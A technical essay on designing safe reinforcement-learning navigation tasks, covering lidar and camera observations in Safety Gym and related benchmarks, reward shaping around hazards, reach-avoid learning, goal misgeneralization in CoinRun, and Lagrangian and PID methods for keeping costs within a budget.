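The object documentation of Safety-Gymnasium prints the linear reading as $O = D/D_{max}$, which grows with distance. The description of the lidar function in Safety-Gymnasium's programming reference contradicts this. It gives a reading of 0.1 for an object at 90% of the maximum distance and 0.9 for one at 10%. The code in OmniSafe agrees with the second description, so the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake in the documentation. The correct version is

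$$O = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{D_{max}}\Big).$$

If the designer sets no maximum distance, the suite uses an exponential reading, $O = e^{-\alpha D}$, instead.

| Distance to hazard's center | Printed formula | Corrected formula | Exponential, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1.2 m | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2.7 m | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| No hazard in that direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

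A sensor rebuilt from the printed formula has a reversed scale. It also reads 0 both for an empty bin and for a hazard directly under the robot, so the agent can't distinguish the safest situation from the most dangerous one.

The exponential reading never reaches zero, so it registers hazards anywhere on the floor, and it changes most when the hazard is close. When the robot moves from 0.5 m to 0.3 m from a hazard's center, the exponential reading changes by 0.13 and the linear one by 0.07. The same 20 cm move at a distance of about 2.6 m changes the exponential reading by only 0.015. Safety Gym uses the exponential form by default, with 10 bins.

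### Tracing rays instead

Both suites also offer a "natural" lidar, which sends one ray per direction through the simulated scene and measures the distance to whatever the ray hits. This is closer to a real sensor, but Safety-Gymnasium warns that it makes tasks significantly harder.

Ray and colleagues made pseudo-lidar the default in Safety Gym because it behaves better for some types of object. One reason is that ray-traced lidar leaves gaps between its rays. With 16 rays, a pillar with a radius of 0.2 m can go undetected between two of them at any distance beyond about 1 m. Flat regions are probably even harder to detect. Safety Gym draws a hazard as a disc 2 cm thick just above the floor, so a horizontal ray from the robot's body is likely to pass over it.

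In the ray-traced version, the sensor for pillars also responds to plain walls, because *engine.py* puts both in the same detection group. Only pillars can have a cost, but an agent with this sensor may learn to avoid both.

For ray-traced output, Safety Gym's code returns $e^{-D}$, where $D is the distance to the object, or 0 if the ray hits nothing. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation instead describes the raw distance, or −1 if the ray hits nothing. On that scale, the value for no object (−1) is close to the value for touching one (0), which may make it harder for a neural network to learn from.

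### What the sensor gives away

With either kind of lidar, each class of object has its own set of readings, as the hazards and the goal do in the Goal task. The agent therefore doesn't have to identify what it detects. A real lidar measures the distance to a surface without identifying it, and it wouldn't detect a painted no-go area. The simulated sensor for one class also isn't blocked by objects of other classes, so it still detects a hazard behind a pillar.

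This simplification is reasonable for comparing training methods because it separates learning to avoid hazards from learning to recognize them. The results are weaker evidence about a robot that must do both. A designer who plans to run the policy on a robot needs a program that recognizes the regions, and should include that program's mistakes in training.

Camera images can reveal the labels too. Safety Gym paints every hazard the same blue and every goal the same green, so an agent can learn to avoid blue without learning what makes a floor dangerous. According to a comment in its code, these colors affect training from pixels.

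### Coordinates, maps and distance fields

Instead of lidar readings, the designer can give the agent a list of coordinates. OmniSafe does this for methods that plan with a learned model of the world. The observation contains each hazard's position relative to the robot, so the program can compute the cost directly from the observation, and the planner can check predicted positions for violations.

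The drawback is that the input has a fixed length. Eight hazards need 16 numbers and ten need 20, so a network trained on the first layout doesn't accept the second. A common fix is to reserve a set number of rows and flag the ones in use. The example configuration for highway-env, the Farama Foundation's driving simulator, does this with 15 rows for vehicles. It also sorts the vehicles, so the network doesn't have to learn that the order of the list is meaningless.

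A map divides the floor around the robot into cells and marks the forbidden ones. It preserves the size and shape of every region, but it needs many more inputs. A distance field gives the signed distance to the nearest boundary and, optionally, its direction. This works for any shape, but the agent gets no information about regions behind the nearest one.

| Observation | Numbers for 8 hazards | Accepts more hazards? | Shows size and shape? |
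|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-lidar, 16 bins | 16 | Yes | No, it measures to the center |
| Relative coordinates | 16 | Only with spare rows | Only with added columns |
| Map, 6 m square, 10 cm cells | 3,600 | Yes | Yes |
| Signed distance and direction | 3 | Yes | Only the nearest edge |
| Color image, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | Yes | Yes, for what is in view |

If the layout is fixed, an agent can memorize where the hazards are from the robot's absolute position alone. OmniSafe's coordinate version includes this position in the observation, while Tomilin and colleagues removed global coordinates from the observations in CRAX.

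### A distance reading in Island Navigation

In the Island Navigation task, AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al.) gives the agent its distance to the nearest water, measured in grid moves, as side information separate from the reward.

A reading of $k$ rules out water in every cell fewer than $k$ moves away, which is $2k^2 - 2k + 1$ cells including the agent's own. A reading of 3 therefore rules out water in 13 cells of a grid that has at most 100. Any single move is safe when the reading is 2 or more. When the reading is 1, at least one neighboring cell is water, but the agent can't tell which from that reading alone. An agent with memory can often narrow this down by combining readings from several cells, without entering the water.

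A simpler agent could turn back whenever the reading falls to 1. It would never enter the water, but it could not cross a strip of land one cell wide, where every cell reads 1.

Both strategies assume that an action moves the agent by at most one cell. Google DeepMind's notes on the code describe the problem as satisfying a safety constraint under unknown environment dynamics. An agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do cannot act safely at the shore, even with an accurate distance reading. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent knows about its own movement as well as about the region.

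### Learning from camera images

An agent that observes through a camera loses most of the help that labeled sensors provide. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods with three kinds of observation: the usual vector of sensor readings, a 64 × 64 image from a camera on the robot, and a 64 × 64 image from an external camera. They ran each combination with ten random seeds.

On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, not even PPO, a standard training method that ignores cost. On the other three (Goal, Push and Circle), every method earned less reward from the robot's camera than from vectors, and even less from the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within their cost budget.

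The vector results suggest that much of this is due to perception. On the easiest Goal task, PPO earned a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4. FOCOPS, a constrained method that limits how far each update changes the policy, earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, almost exactly the budget. Avoiding most hazards therefore had no visible effect on reward when the robot had labeled sensors. The robot, task and budget were the same with a camera, so the constraint alone can't explain the losses.

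The outside camera did worse even though it can show hazards behind the robot, probably because the agent first has to find itself in the image and work out which way it is facing. Resolution may also matter. If 64 pixels span 6 m of floor, each pixel covers about 9 cm, nearly the radius of a small robot.

The five failures are weaker evidence about vision than they seem, because the paper's camera agents receive a single frame, which doesn't show speed. One of the five tasks has a speed limit, and three others involve walking, where an agent needs to know how its body is moving. Testing agents with several stacked frames or with the body's own sensor readings would show how much of the failure comes from missing information.

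HASARD uses larger images of 160 × 120 pixels with a 90° field of view, so the agent can't see three quarters of its surroundings at any moment. Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of making these images easier to use.

The first was segmentation, which uses the simulator's true labels to replace each pixel's color with a fixed color for the type of object. They tried it on the second level of a task in which the agent collects weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity. With segmentation, PPOPID, a Lagrange-multiplier method that adjusts the multiplier more responsively, earned 21% more reward at a similar safety cost. This result roughly measures how much labels help an agent that otherwise has to recognize objects itself, though it comes from only one task and one method.

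The second was a depth channel, which adds each pixel's distance from the camera. Adding depth raised PPO's reward by 34% on the second level of a task in which the agent climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for harmful falls. But PPO ignores cost, and with ordinary images it incurred a cost of 608 on this level, compared with 51 for PPOPID. The experiment shows that depth helps an agent get down the cave, but not that it helps the agent do so safely.

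According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* page, the agent receives camera images only if the task's name includes the suffix "Vision". Without it, even tasks designed for vision give the agent vectors, which anyone repeating such comparisons could miss.

### Randomizing the layout

An agent with good sensors may not learn to use them. If the hazards never move, a policy can ignore its lidar and repeat a route that worked. This is especially easy in Safety Gym when the designer turns off layout randomization. *engine.py* then resets its random number generator to the same seed before building each layout, so the hazards, the robot's starting position and heading, and the first goal are the same in every episode, and the agent could reach that goal without using its sensors.

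Layout randomization puts hazards in new positions each time, so the agent can avoid them consistently only by responding to its sensor readings. Ray and colleagues adopted it because many earlier benchmarks required little or no generalization. This is a particular problem for safety because conditions often change after training.

Random layouts still contain regularities that an agent can exploit. With Safety Gym's default spacing, every hazard's edge is at least 0.5 m from the robot's center at the start. The agent can learn that moving half a meter in any direction from the start is always safe, which isn't guaranteed on a real floor. Similarly, if the goal always appears in the same area, the agent learns to go to that area instead of to the goal.

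### Holding out layouts for testing

Safety Gym has no separate training and test layouts, although Ray and colleagues note that its tools support such a split. The simplest way to make one is to use different random seeds, but the seed ranges can overlap because the code adds 1 to the seed at every reset. A training run of 10 million steps that starts at seed 0 uses seeds 1 to 10,000, so a test that starts at seed 5,000 would replay layouts from training. This hardly matters if the agent saw each layout only once, but it is a serious problem if the agent trained many times on a small set of layouts.

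New seeds test the agent only on new positions of the regions. To find out whether it has learned a general rule, the designer has to vary something that stayed fixed during training, such as the number, size or shape of the regions. Changing only the number of hazards gives a clearer answer than using a suite's difficulty levels. For example, an agent trained at level 1 of the Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium can run at level 2 if its observation has the same format, but level 2 adds nine vases as well as two hazards.

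The published scores by level don't measure whether a policy generalizes to levels it wasn't trained on. The main results in CRAX (2026) and HASARD (2025) come from agents trained and tested at the same level, so a lower score at a harder level shows that the task is harder to learn. Both papers also report results for agents trained on progressively harder levels, but those agents practiced on the final level before the test.

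Pseudo-lidar measures the distance to a hazard's center, so its readings don't depend on the hazard's size, and an agent fails predictably when hazards are larger in testing than in training. An agent trained on hazards with a radius of 0.3 m learns that it crosses the edge at a reading of 0.9. If the test hazards have a radius of 0.5 m, the edge is at a reading of 0.83, and an agent that skirts the old edge drives up to 20 cm inside the new one.

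Training on hazards of both sizes doesn't fix this, because the agent still can't tell them apart. To be safe, it would have to stay at least 0.5 m from every hazard's center, which rules out 2.8 times as much floor as necessary around each small one. Adding each hazard's radius to the observation, or measuring distance to the hazard's edge instead of its center, lets the agent pass small hazards closely and give large ones more room.

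## Placing the goal area

Most navigation tasks reward the agent as the Goal task does, with a bonus for entering the goal area and a small reward at each step for progress toward it. The progress reward makes learning practical, because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance. It can also lead the agent into a hazard on the way.

### A hazard shaped like a U

Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task bases the step reward on straight-line distance, which takes no account of hazards. Suppose the goal is 4 m ahead of the robot, and a U-shaped hazard surrounds the robot on three sides, open at the back. The base of the U starts 1 m ahead and is 0.3 m thick. To avoid it, the robot has to back out, move sideways and drive round, a detour of 8.8 m. With one unit of reward per meter of progress, the detour pays as follows:

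| Part of the detour | Distance to goal afterward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m back | 5.0 m | −1.0 |
| 2 m sideways | 5.4 m | −0.4 |
| 3 m forward, past the hazard | 2.8 m | +2.6 |
| 2.8 m diagonally to the goal | 0 m | +2.8 |

The total is 4, the same as for driving straight through the hazard. This holds for every route, because the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T).$$

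The rewards come in a different order, however. The robot loses 1.4 units of reward over the first 3 m of the detour, but gains some with every step toward the hazard. Early in training, a robot that tries short movements in each direction therefore learns to go forward. At 2 cm per step, it spends only 15 steps inside the hazard, so an indicator cost with a budget of 25 would allow the crossing in every episode.

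Because of discounting, later progress doesn't make up for this early disadvantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, the progress rewards sum to 1.73 for the direct route and −0.54 for the detour. Driving to the hazard's inner edge and stopping there gives a return of 0.79 and incurs no safety cost, so an agent with a cost budget of zero may well learn to do that. The detour takes about 441 steps, which discounts a goal bonus to 1.2% of its face value. The bonus would have to exceed about 112 to make the detour better than stopping at the edge.

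A reward for being near the goal, rather than for approaching it, makes parking even more attractive. In CRAX's Reach task, Tomilin and colleagues reward the robot arm at every step according to its current distance from the target. With such a reward, a robot parked at the inner edge of the U would keep earning it until the episode ended.

### Path length and potentials

The designer can measure distance along the shortest permitted route instead. The simulator can compute this distance by searching outward from the goal over a grid of free cells, and has to repeat the search whenever the layout changes. In the example, backing out of the U now earns reward from the first step, and driving toward the base of the U loses reward.

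Rewarding reductions in path length can also favor crossing the hazard. The permitted route to the goal is 9.8 m long from the hazard's inner edge but 2.7 m from its outer edge. If this distance falls evenly across the hazard, a robot that drives through earns 7.1 units of reward in 15 steps. The discounted return is 4.0 for the crossing and 2.0 for the detour.

Potential-based shaping removes this distortion. The designer assigns each state a potential $\phi(s)$, such as the negative distance to the goal, and adds

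$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discounted sum over an episode is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the goal, every route from the same start to the goal earns the same total shaping reward, however long it takes. Over a long episode, an agent that never arrives earns almost the same amount, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks toward zero. The choice of policy therefore depends on the goal bonus and the safety cost, not the shaping term. The ordinary progress reward is the same formula with $\gamma = 1$, which is neutral only if the learner doesn't discount.

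| Step reward, discounted at 0.99 | Cross the hazard | Detour | Stop at the inner edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, straight line | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Progress, path length | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Potential, straight line | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Potential, path length | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The last two rows differ in the rewards an agent gets early in training. With the straight-line potential, the first step forward earns 0.060 and the first step back earns 0.020, so the agent still drifts toward the hazard. With the path-length potential, the step back earns more than the step forward (0.108 against 0.068). Path length is probably the best default potential when the designer knows where the regions are. The designer still needs to add a cost for entering a region or block entry, because the agent reaches the bonus sooner by crossing.

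There is strong evidence that shaping helps learning. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) trained several standard methods with a reward only at the goal, and all rarely reached it. Several of those methods reached the goal reliably on some tasks once the reward included a distance-based potential.

In tasks where a new goal appears after each success, the designer also has to recompute the previous distance for the new goal. Otherwise the agent loses progress reward when it succeeds, because the new goal is farther away than the one it just reached.

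### Conflict by design

Some benchmarks put the best-paid behavior inside the forbidden region on purpose. In CRAX's Circle task, the reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{\alpha\, v_{\tan}}{1 + |R - R^*|},$$

where $v_{\tan}$ is the robot's speed around the circle, $R$ its distance from the center and $R^*$ the target radius. (The published formula lacks the absolute-value bars, but the task description penalizes deviation in either direction.) The target orbit crosses the boundary of the permitted area. If the target radius were 1.5 m, a robot that kept to a radius of 0.9 m would earn 62.5% as much per step at the same speed.

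PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of about 127 at all three difficulty levels. In the episode Tomilin and colleagues plot from the hardest level, it circled outside the boundary throughout. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds the budget, followed a tighter loop inside the boundary. Its reward fell from 114.5 at the first level to 88.4 at the second and 67.4 at the third as the boundary shrank and hazards appeared, while its cost stayed close to the budget of 25.

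A goal area that puts reward in conflict with the safety constraint tests constraint handling better than a task in which satisfying the constraint barely reduces reward. At the first level of CRAX's Goal task, as described earlier, a constrained agent earned as much reward as an unconstrained one. A designer can measure the conflict by training one agent without the constraint. If that agent stays within the cost budget anyway, a constrained agent's low cost is little evidence that its method works. Outside a benchmark, the conflict is usually a mistake, and moving the goal area takes less work than training an agent to satisfy the constraint despite the conflict.

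### Reach-avoid learning

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) treats the goal as something to maximize and the forbidden region as something to limit. Reach-avoid learning makes both into requirements: the agent must enter the goal area, and must not enter the forbidden region before it does. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define the two regions with margin functions:

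- $l(s)$ is zero or negative in the goal area and positive elsewhere.
- $g(s)$ is positive in the forbidden region and zero or negative elsewhere. For a keep-out zone, it is the signed distance with its sign reversed.

A trajectory's score is

$$\min_{\tau}\, \max\Big\{ l(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\}.$$

For each possible arrival time $\tau$, the formula takes the worse of two numbers: how far the agent is from the goal at that time, and how close it has come to the forbidden region (or how deep inside it has been). It then picks the best arrival time. The score is zero or negative only if the agent reaches the goal without having entered the forbidden region. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest score available from $s$. It satisfies

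$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_a V(s') \big\} \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$.

A learning algorithm can't rely on this equation alone. If a robot can only stand still, at a place where $g = -1$ and $l = 2$, any value from −1 to 2 satisfies it, so a wrong initial guess may never correct itself. Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor, which they interpret as the probability that the episode continues:

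$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

This version has exactly one solution. For the robot that can only stand still, it is 2, which correctly indicates failure. (The Q-learning rule printed in the paper takes a maximum over the next action. Since low values are good here, it should be a minimum.)

Consider a chain of three states, in which the agent moves from a start to a middle state and then to the goal, where it stays. The goal margins are 2, 1 and −1, and $g$ is −1 wherever the agent may be. At a discount factor of 0.9, the goal has a value of −1. The middle state has

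$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \max\{-1, \min\{1, -1\}\} = -0.8,$$

and the start has

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \max\{-1, \min\{2, -0.8\}\} = -0.52.$$

If the middle state is forbidden, with $g = 1$, its value rises to 1 and the start's to 1.1.

| Case | Start | Middle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle permitted, no discounting | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle permitted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
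| Middle permitted, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle forbidden, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.1 | 1 | −1 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the start has a positive value although a safe route exists. The value turns negative only when the factor exceeds about 0.78. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted solution may miss safe states like this one but never marks a state as safe if no safe route to the goal exists. Under mild conditions, its safe set approaches the true one as the factor approaches 1.

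### What the sign of the value guarantees

In a reward-plus-cost problem, a robot that never moves satisfies the constraint, and one that briefly crosses a hazard may also satisfy it. The sign of the reach-avoid value rules out both, because the robot must reach the goal without entering a hazard, regardless of its speed, reward or caution.

The reach-avoid value also correctly rejects states from which a robot could either reach the goal or stay safe forever, but not both. A car moving too fast to turn might be in such a state. Checking separately whether the robot can reach the goal and whether it can stay safe would pass these states.

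The guarantee ends when the robot reaches the goal area, so a robot that enters at full speed and then slides into a hazard has still met the specification. If the episode continues after the goal, the designer should limit the goal area to states where the robot can remain safe.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further, because they only approximate the value. Hsu and colleagues trained one on a simulated car with a limited turning rate and measured how often it predicted success when the learned policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on the turning limit. For a simulated lunar lander it was 20%. Running the policy forward in an accurate simulator before trusting a prediction removes these false successes, and one method of blocking unsafe actions is based on this check.

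Hsu and colleagues compared reach-avoid learning with ordinary learning from a sum of costs on a map with a moving point, a target and several obstacles. The ordinary learner did well only with a suitable collision penalty, and even then it often passed close to the obstacles. On a second map with two thin obstacles, it failed to steer round them from the central area below. The reach-avoid learner succeeded there, except in some places near the upper edge of the area from which the point can safely reach the target. However, on the first map the ordinary learner used a discount factor of 0.95, while the reach-avoid learner ended at 0.9999. At 0.95, a target 100 steps away contributes only 0.6% of its value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective's form.

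### Reaching the goal at the lowest effort

A safe route can still waste energy. Work by So and colleagues adds a quantity to minimize, such as energy use, to the two reach-avoid requirements. They call this quantity "cost", but it is called "effort" here to distinguish it from the safety cost.

The RC-PPO method adds two numbers to the state: one records whether the agent has ever entered the forbidden region, and the other is an effort allowance that falls as the agent uses it. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal without ever having entered the forbidden region and with an allowance of at least zero. Each training run starts with a random allowance, so the policy learns to act under many different allowances. After training, a search finds the smallest allowance with which the agent still succeeds from a given state.

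So and colleagues argue that no weighted sum or budget can replace this, and give an example with two equally likely starting states:

| Start | Action | Effort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, to a goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right, to a goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left, to a goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | Right, to a dead end | 0 | 0 |

Of the policies that always reach a goal, going left from both states takes the least effort, 20 on average. If the designer subtracts effort times a weight $w$ from the reward, the agent goes left from A only when $w$ is above 1 and from B only when $w$ is below 2/3, so no weight makes it go left from both. If the designer instead caps average effort at 20, the agent goes right from A and takes the dead end from B a third of the time.

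The example depends on giving a reward of 10 at one goal and 20 at the others. If every goal gave 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would produce the right policy. More generally, in a deterministic world without discounting, an equal and sufficiently large bonus at every goal is enough to produce it. The reward is only one choice, as So and colleagues acknowledge, but their claim that finding a good one requires knowing the best policy seems too strong.

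The experiments with RC-PPO are more convincing. It used up to 57% less effort than existing methods at comparable success rates, and it beat every setting in a broad search over reward weights for PPO. On a pendulum task, it used 35.3 units of additional energy, against 92.0 for the next best method that reliably succeeded. With heavy noise in the controls, the gap narrowed to 132.9 against 150.2. The pendulum task has no forbidden region, so these results measure only effort. If two policies both miss the goal, RC-PPO can give them the same value even when only one entered the forbidden region, which is a weakness for safety.

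RC-PPO's theory assumes that actions have predictable results. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead require success with at least a chosen probability $p$. They set $l = -M$ in the goal area and $g = M$ in the forbidden region, with $g = -M$ elsewhere, and solve

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} \Big\}.$$

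Pan and colleagues prove that when $V(s)$ is negative, $-V(s)/M$ is a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound can be very loose, because it is only $\gamma^T$ for a policy that always succeeds after $T$ steps. For the 441-step detour round the U-shaped hazard, the bound would be 1.2% even if the policy always succeeded. They therefore divide the bound by an estimate of this discounting effect. The corrected value is more useful for training but is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

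With the same amount of training, Pan and colleagues' method reached the goal safely in 78% of runs on a version of Safety Gym's Goal task, compared with 62% for RC-PPO. On a simulated aircraft, the figures were 89% and 74%. The goal margin $l$ accounts for much of this performance. When they used an equation that gives a signal only at the goal, the success rate on a hopping robot fell from 94% to 32%.

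In these experiments, $p$ was 0.5. On the hopping robot, values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates, while values of 0.8 and above sharply increased effort for little extra success. In practice, $p$ is therefore more like a tuning parameter than a guaranteed success rate.

### Zones with labels

Reach-avoid tasks have one goal and one forbidden region. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, extends this to any number of labeled places. "Visit A at some point, and never enter B" becomes

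$$\mathsf{F}\,A \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg B,$$

where $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". The reach-avoid requirement is slightly weaker, $\neg B\ \mathsf{U}\ A$, or "not B until A". After reaching A, the robot may enter B under the second formula but not under the first. Pan and colleagues describe reach-avoid tasks as a special case of this logic.

ZoneEnv, an environment built on Safety Gym, has colored zones whose roles depend on the task formula. A yellow zone may be the goal in one episode and forbidden in the next, so the agent has to observe the formula as well as the zones.

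The agent also has to track how much of the formula it has completed. For "visit A, then C, and never B", a small automaton can do this. It starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot enters A, and accepts when the robot then enters C. Entering B at any time leads to a failure state. Without the automaton's state in its observation, an agent standing between A and C can't determine which to visit next. Later methods for such tasks break the formula into a sequence of reach-avoid steps, here "reach A while avoiding B" and then "reach C while avoiding B". An agent can reuse what it has learned about single steps in new formulas, but it may finish one step in a place where it can't complete the next.

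### Agents that learn the place instead of the goal

If the goal area is always in the same place, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to seek the goal or the place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

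The agent could still avoid obstacles, so Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure. A navigation robot with the same fault could avoid every hazard on its way to a spot where there is no goal, and its safety cost would not show the fault.

The critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the end wall was passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

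Varying the goal's position helps, but the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the agent seeks cheese. They enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task avoids the simplest version of this fault by drawing positions uniformly, from a square 3 m wide at the first constrained level.

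Agents can learn to use color as a shortcut, as well as position. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Safety Gym's fixed colors for goals and hazards could lead agents to make the same mistake.

Success rates can hide the fault, because an agent often picks up the coin in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.5%, and the small difference could come from better obstacle avoidance. A designer who moves the goal in a test should therefore also measure how often an agent that ignores the goal reaches it by accident.

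*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why moving the goal in a few training layouts may not stop an agent from learning to go to the goal's usual place. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is away from its usual place in 1% of training layouts. An agent that always goes to the usual place loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can produce it. If the goal is elsewhere in 90% of layouts after training, and the agent can lose more than 0.8 each time it misses the goal, its average loss can exceed 0.72. The paper's theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it is consistent with the improvement from 2% randomization in CoinRun.

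One remedy for goal misgeneralization is to select training layouts by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that layout. An agent that ignores the goal has high regret wherever the goal has moved, so a program that searches for high regret produces more of those layouts. In theory, an agent trained to within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 under any mix of layouts that the simulator can generate. In gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary layout randomization, although they did not always find the ideal policy. The approach requires a reward that is correct in the unusual layouts and a simulator that can generate them, so it can't help if the designer hard-coded the goal's position.

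## Training an agent under a cost budget

When the environment returns reward and cost separately, the training method has to trade off reward against cost. Most methods give cost a weight relative to reward and adjust that weight during training.

### The Lagrangian method

The constrained problem asks for the highest expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ with an expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ of at most $d$. The Lagrangian combines both into one expression, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

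$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent could pick $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers $L$, without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L = J_r$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the most reward among those within budget, so the constrained problem is the same as

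$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda).$$

Training alternates between the two sides. With $\lambda$ fixed, the agent learns from $r - \lambda c$ by an ordinary method such as PPO. The program then measures the average episode cost and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers $L$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Take a limit of 25, a learning rate $K_I$ of 0.05 and a starting multiplier of 0. If the average episode cost is 60, then 40, then 20, the updates are:

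| Average cost | Excess over 25 | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 40 | 15 | +0.75 | 2.50 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.25 | 2.25 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. With a multiplier of 1.75, a shortcut that gains 4 units of reward but takes 2 steps on a hazard is still worth taking, because $4 - 2 \times 1.75 = 0.5$. With a multiplier of 2.5, the shortcut has a net loss of 1 unit, and the agent starts to learn another route.

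The program has to change the multiplier $\lambda$ in small steps because $L$ is linear in $\lambda$, so solving for the best multiplier exactly would always give either 0 or the largest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a bang-bang response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method avoids it by using an objective whose best multiplier can lie between those two values, and finds that multiplier by numerical search.

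### Why the cost overshoots

In the last row of the table, the cost is below the limit, yet the multiplier is higher than it was just after the cost of 60. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit. By the time the multiplier has come down, the agent is taking risks again.

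A simple model gives the cycle. Let $e$ be the excess cost, and suppose that it falls at a rate proportional to how far the price is above the level $\lambda^*$ that would hold it steady:

$$\dot e = -b\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\, e.$$

Together these give $\ddot e = -b K_I\, e$, the equation of a spring without friction. The cost oscillates around the limit with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{bK_I}$ and never settles, and the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Real training has some friction, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments, and its plots include this quarter-cycle lag.

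Their remedy is PID control, a standard technique in control engineering that combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D \max(0,\ \text{rise in cost since the last update})\Big).$$

The ordinary update is the integral term alone. With $K_P$ also at 0.05 and no derivative term, the same three costs give prices of 3.5, 3.25 and 2.0. The price now responds strongly to the first violation and starts to fall while the cost is still over the limit but improving. In the spring model, the proportional term acts as friction:

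$$\ddot e + bK_P\,\dot e + bK_I\, e = 0.$$

The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, a $K_D$ of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the sum even though the agent is still within budget.

Raising $K_I$ alone also makes the swings shorter and smaller, as the spring model predicts and Stooke and colleagues observed. Beyond a point, however, reward fell because the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes with every noisy cost estimate, leaving the agent little chance to learn from reward. Adding the proportional term kept the cost steady and the return high over a wide range of $K_I$.

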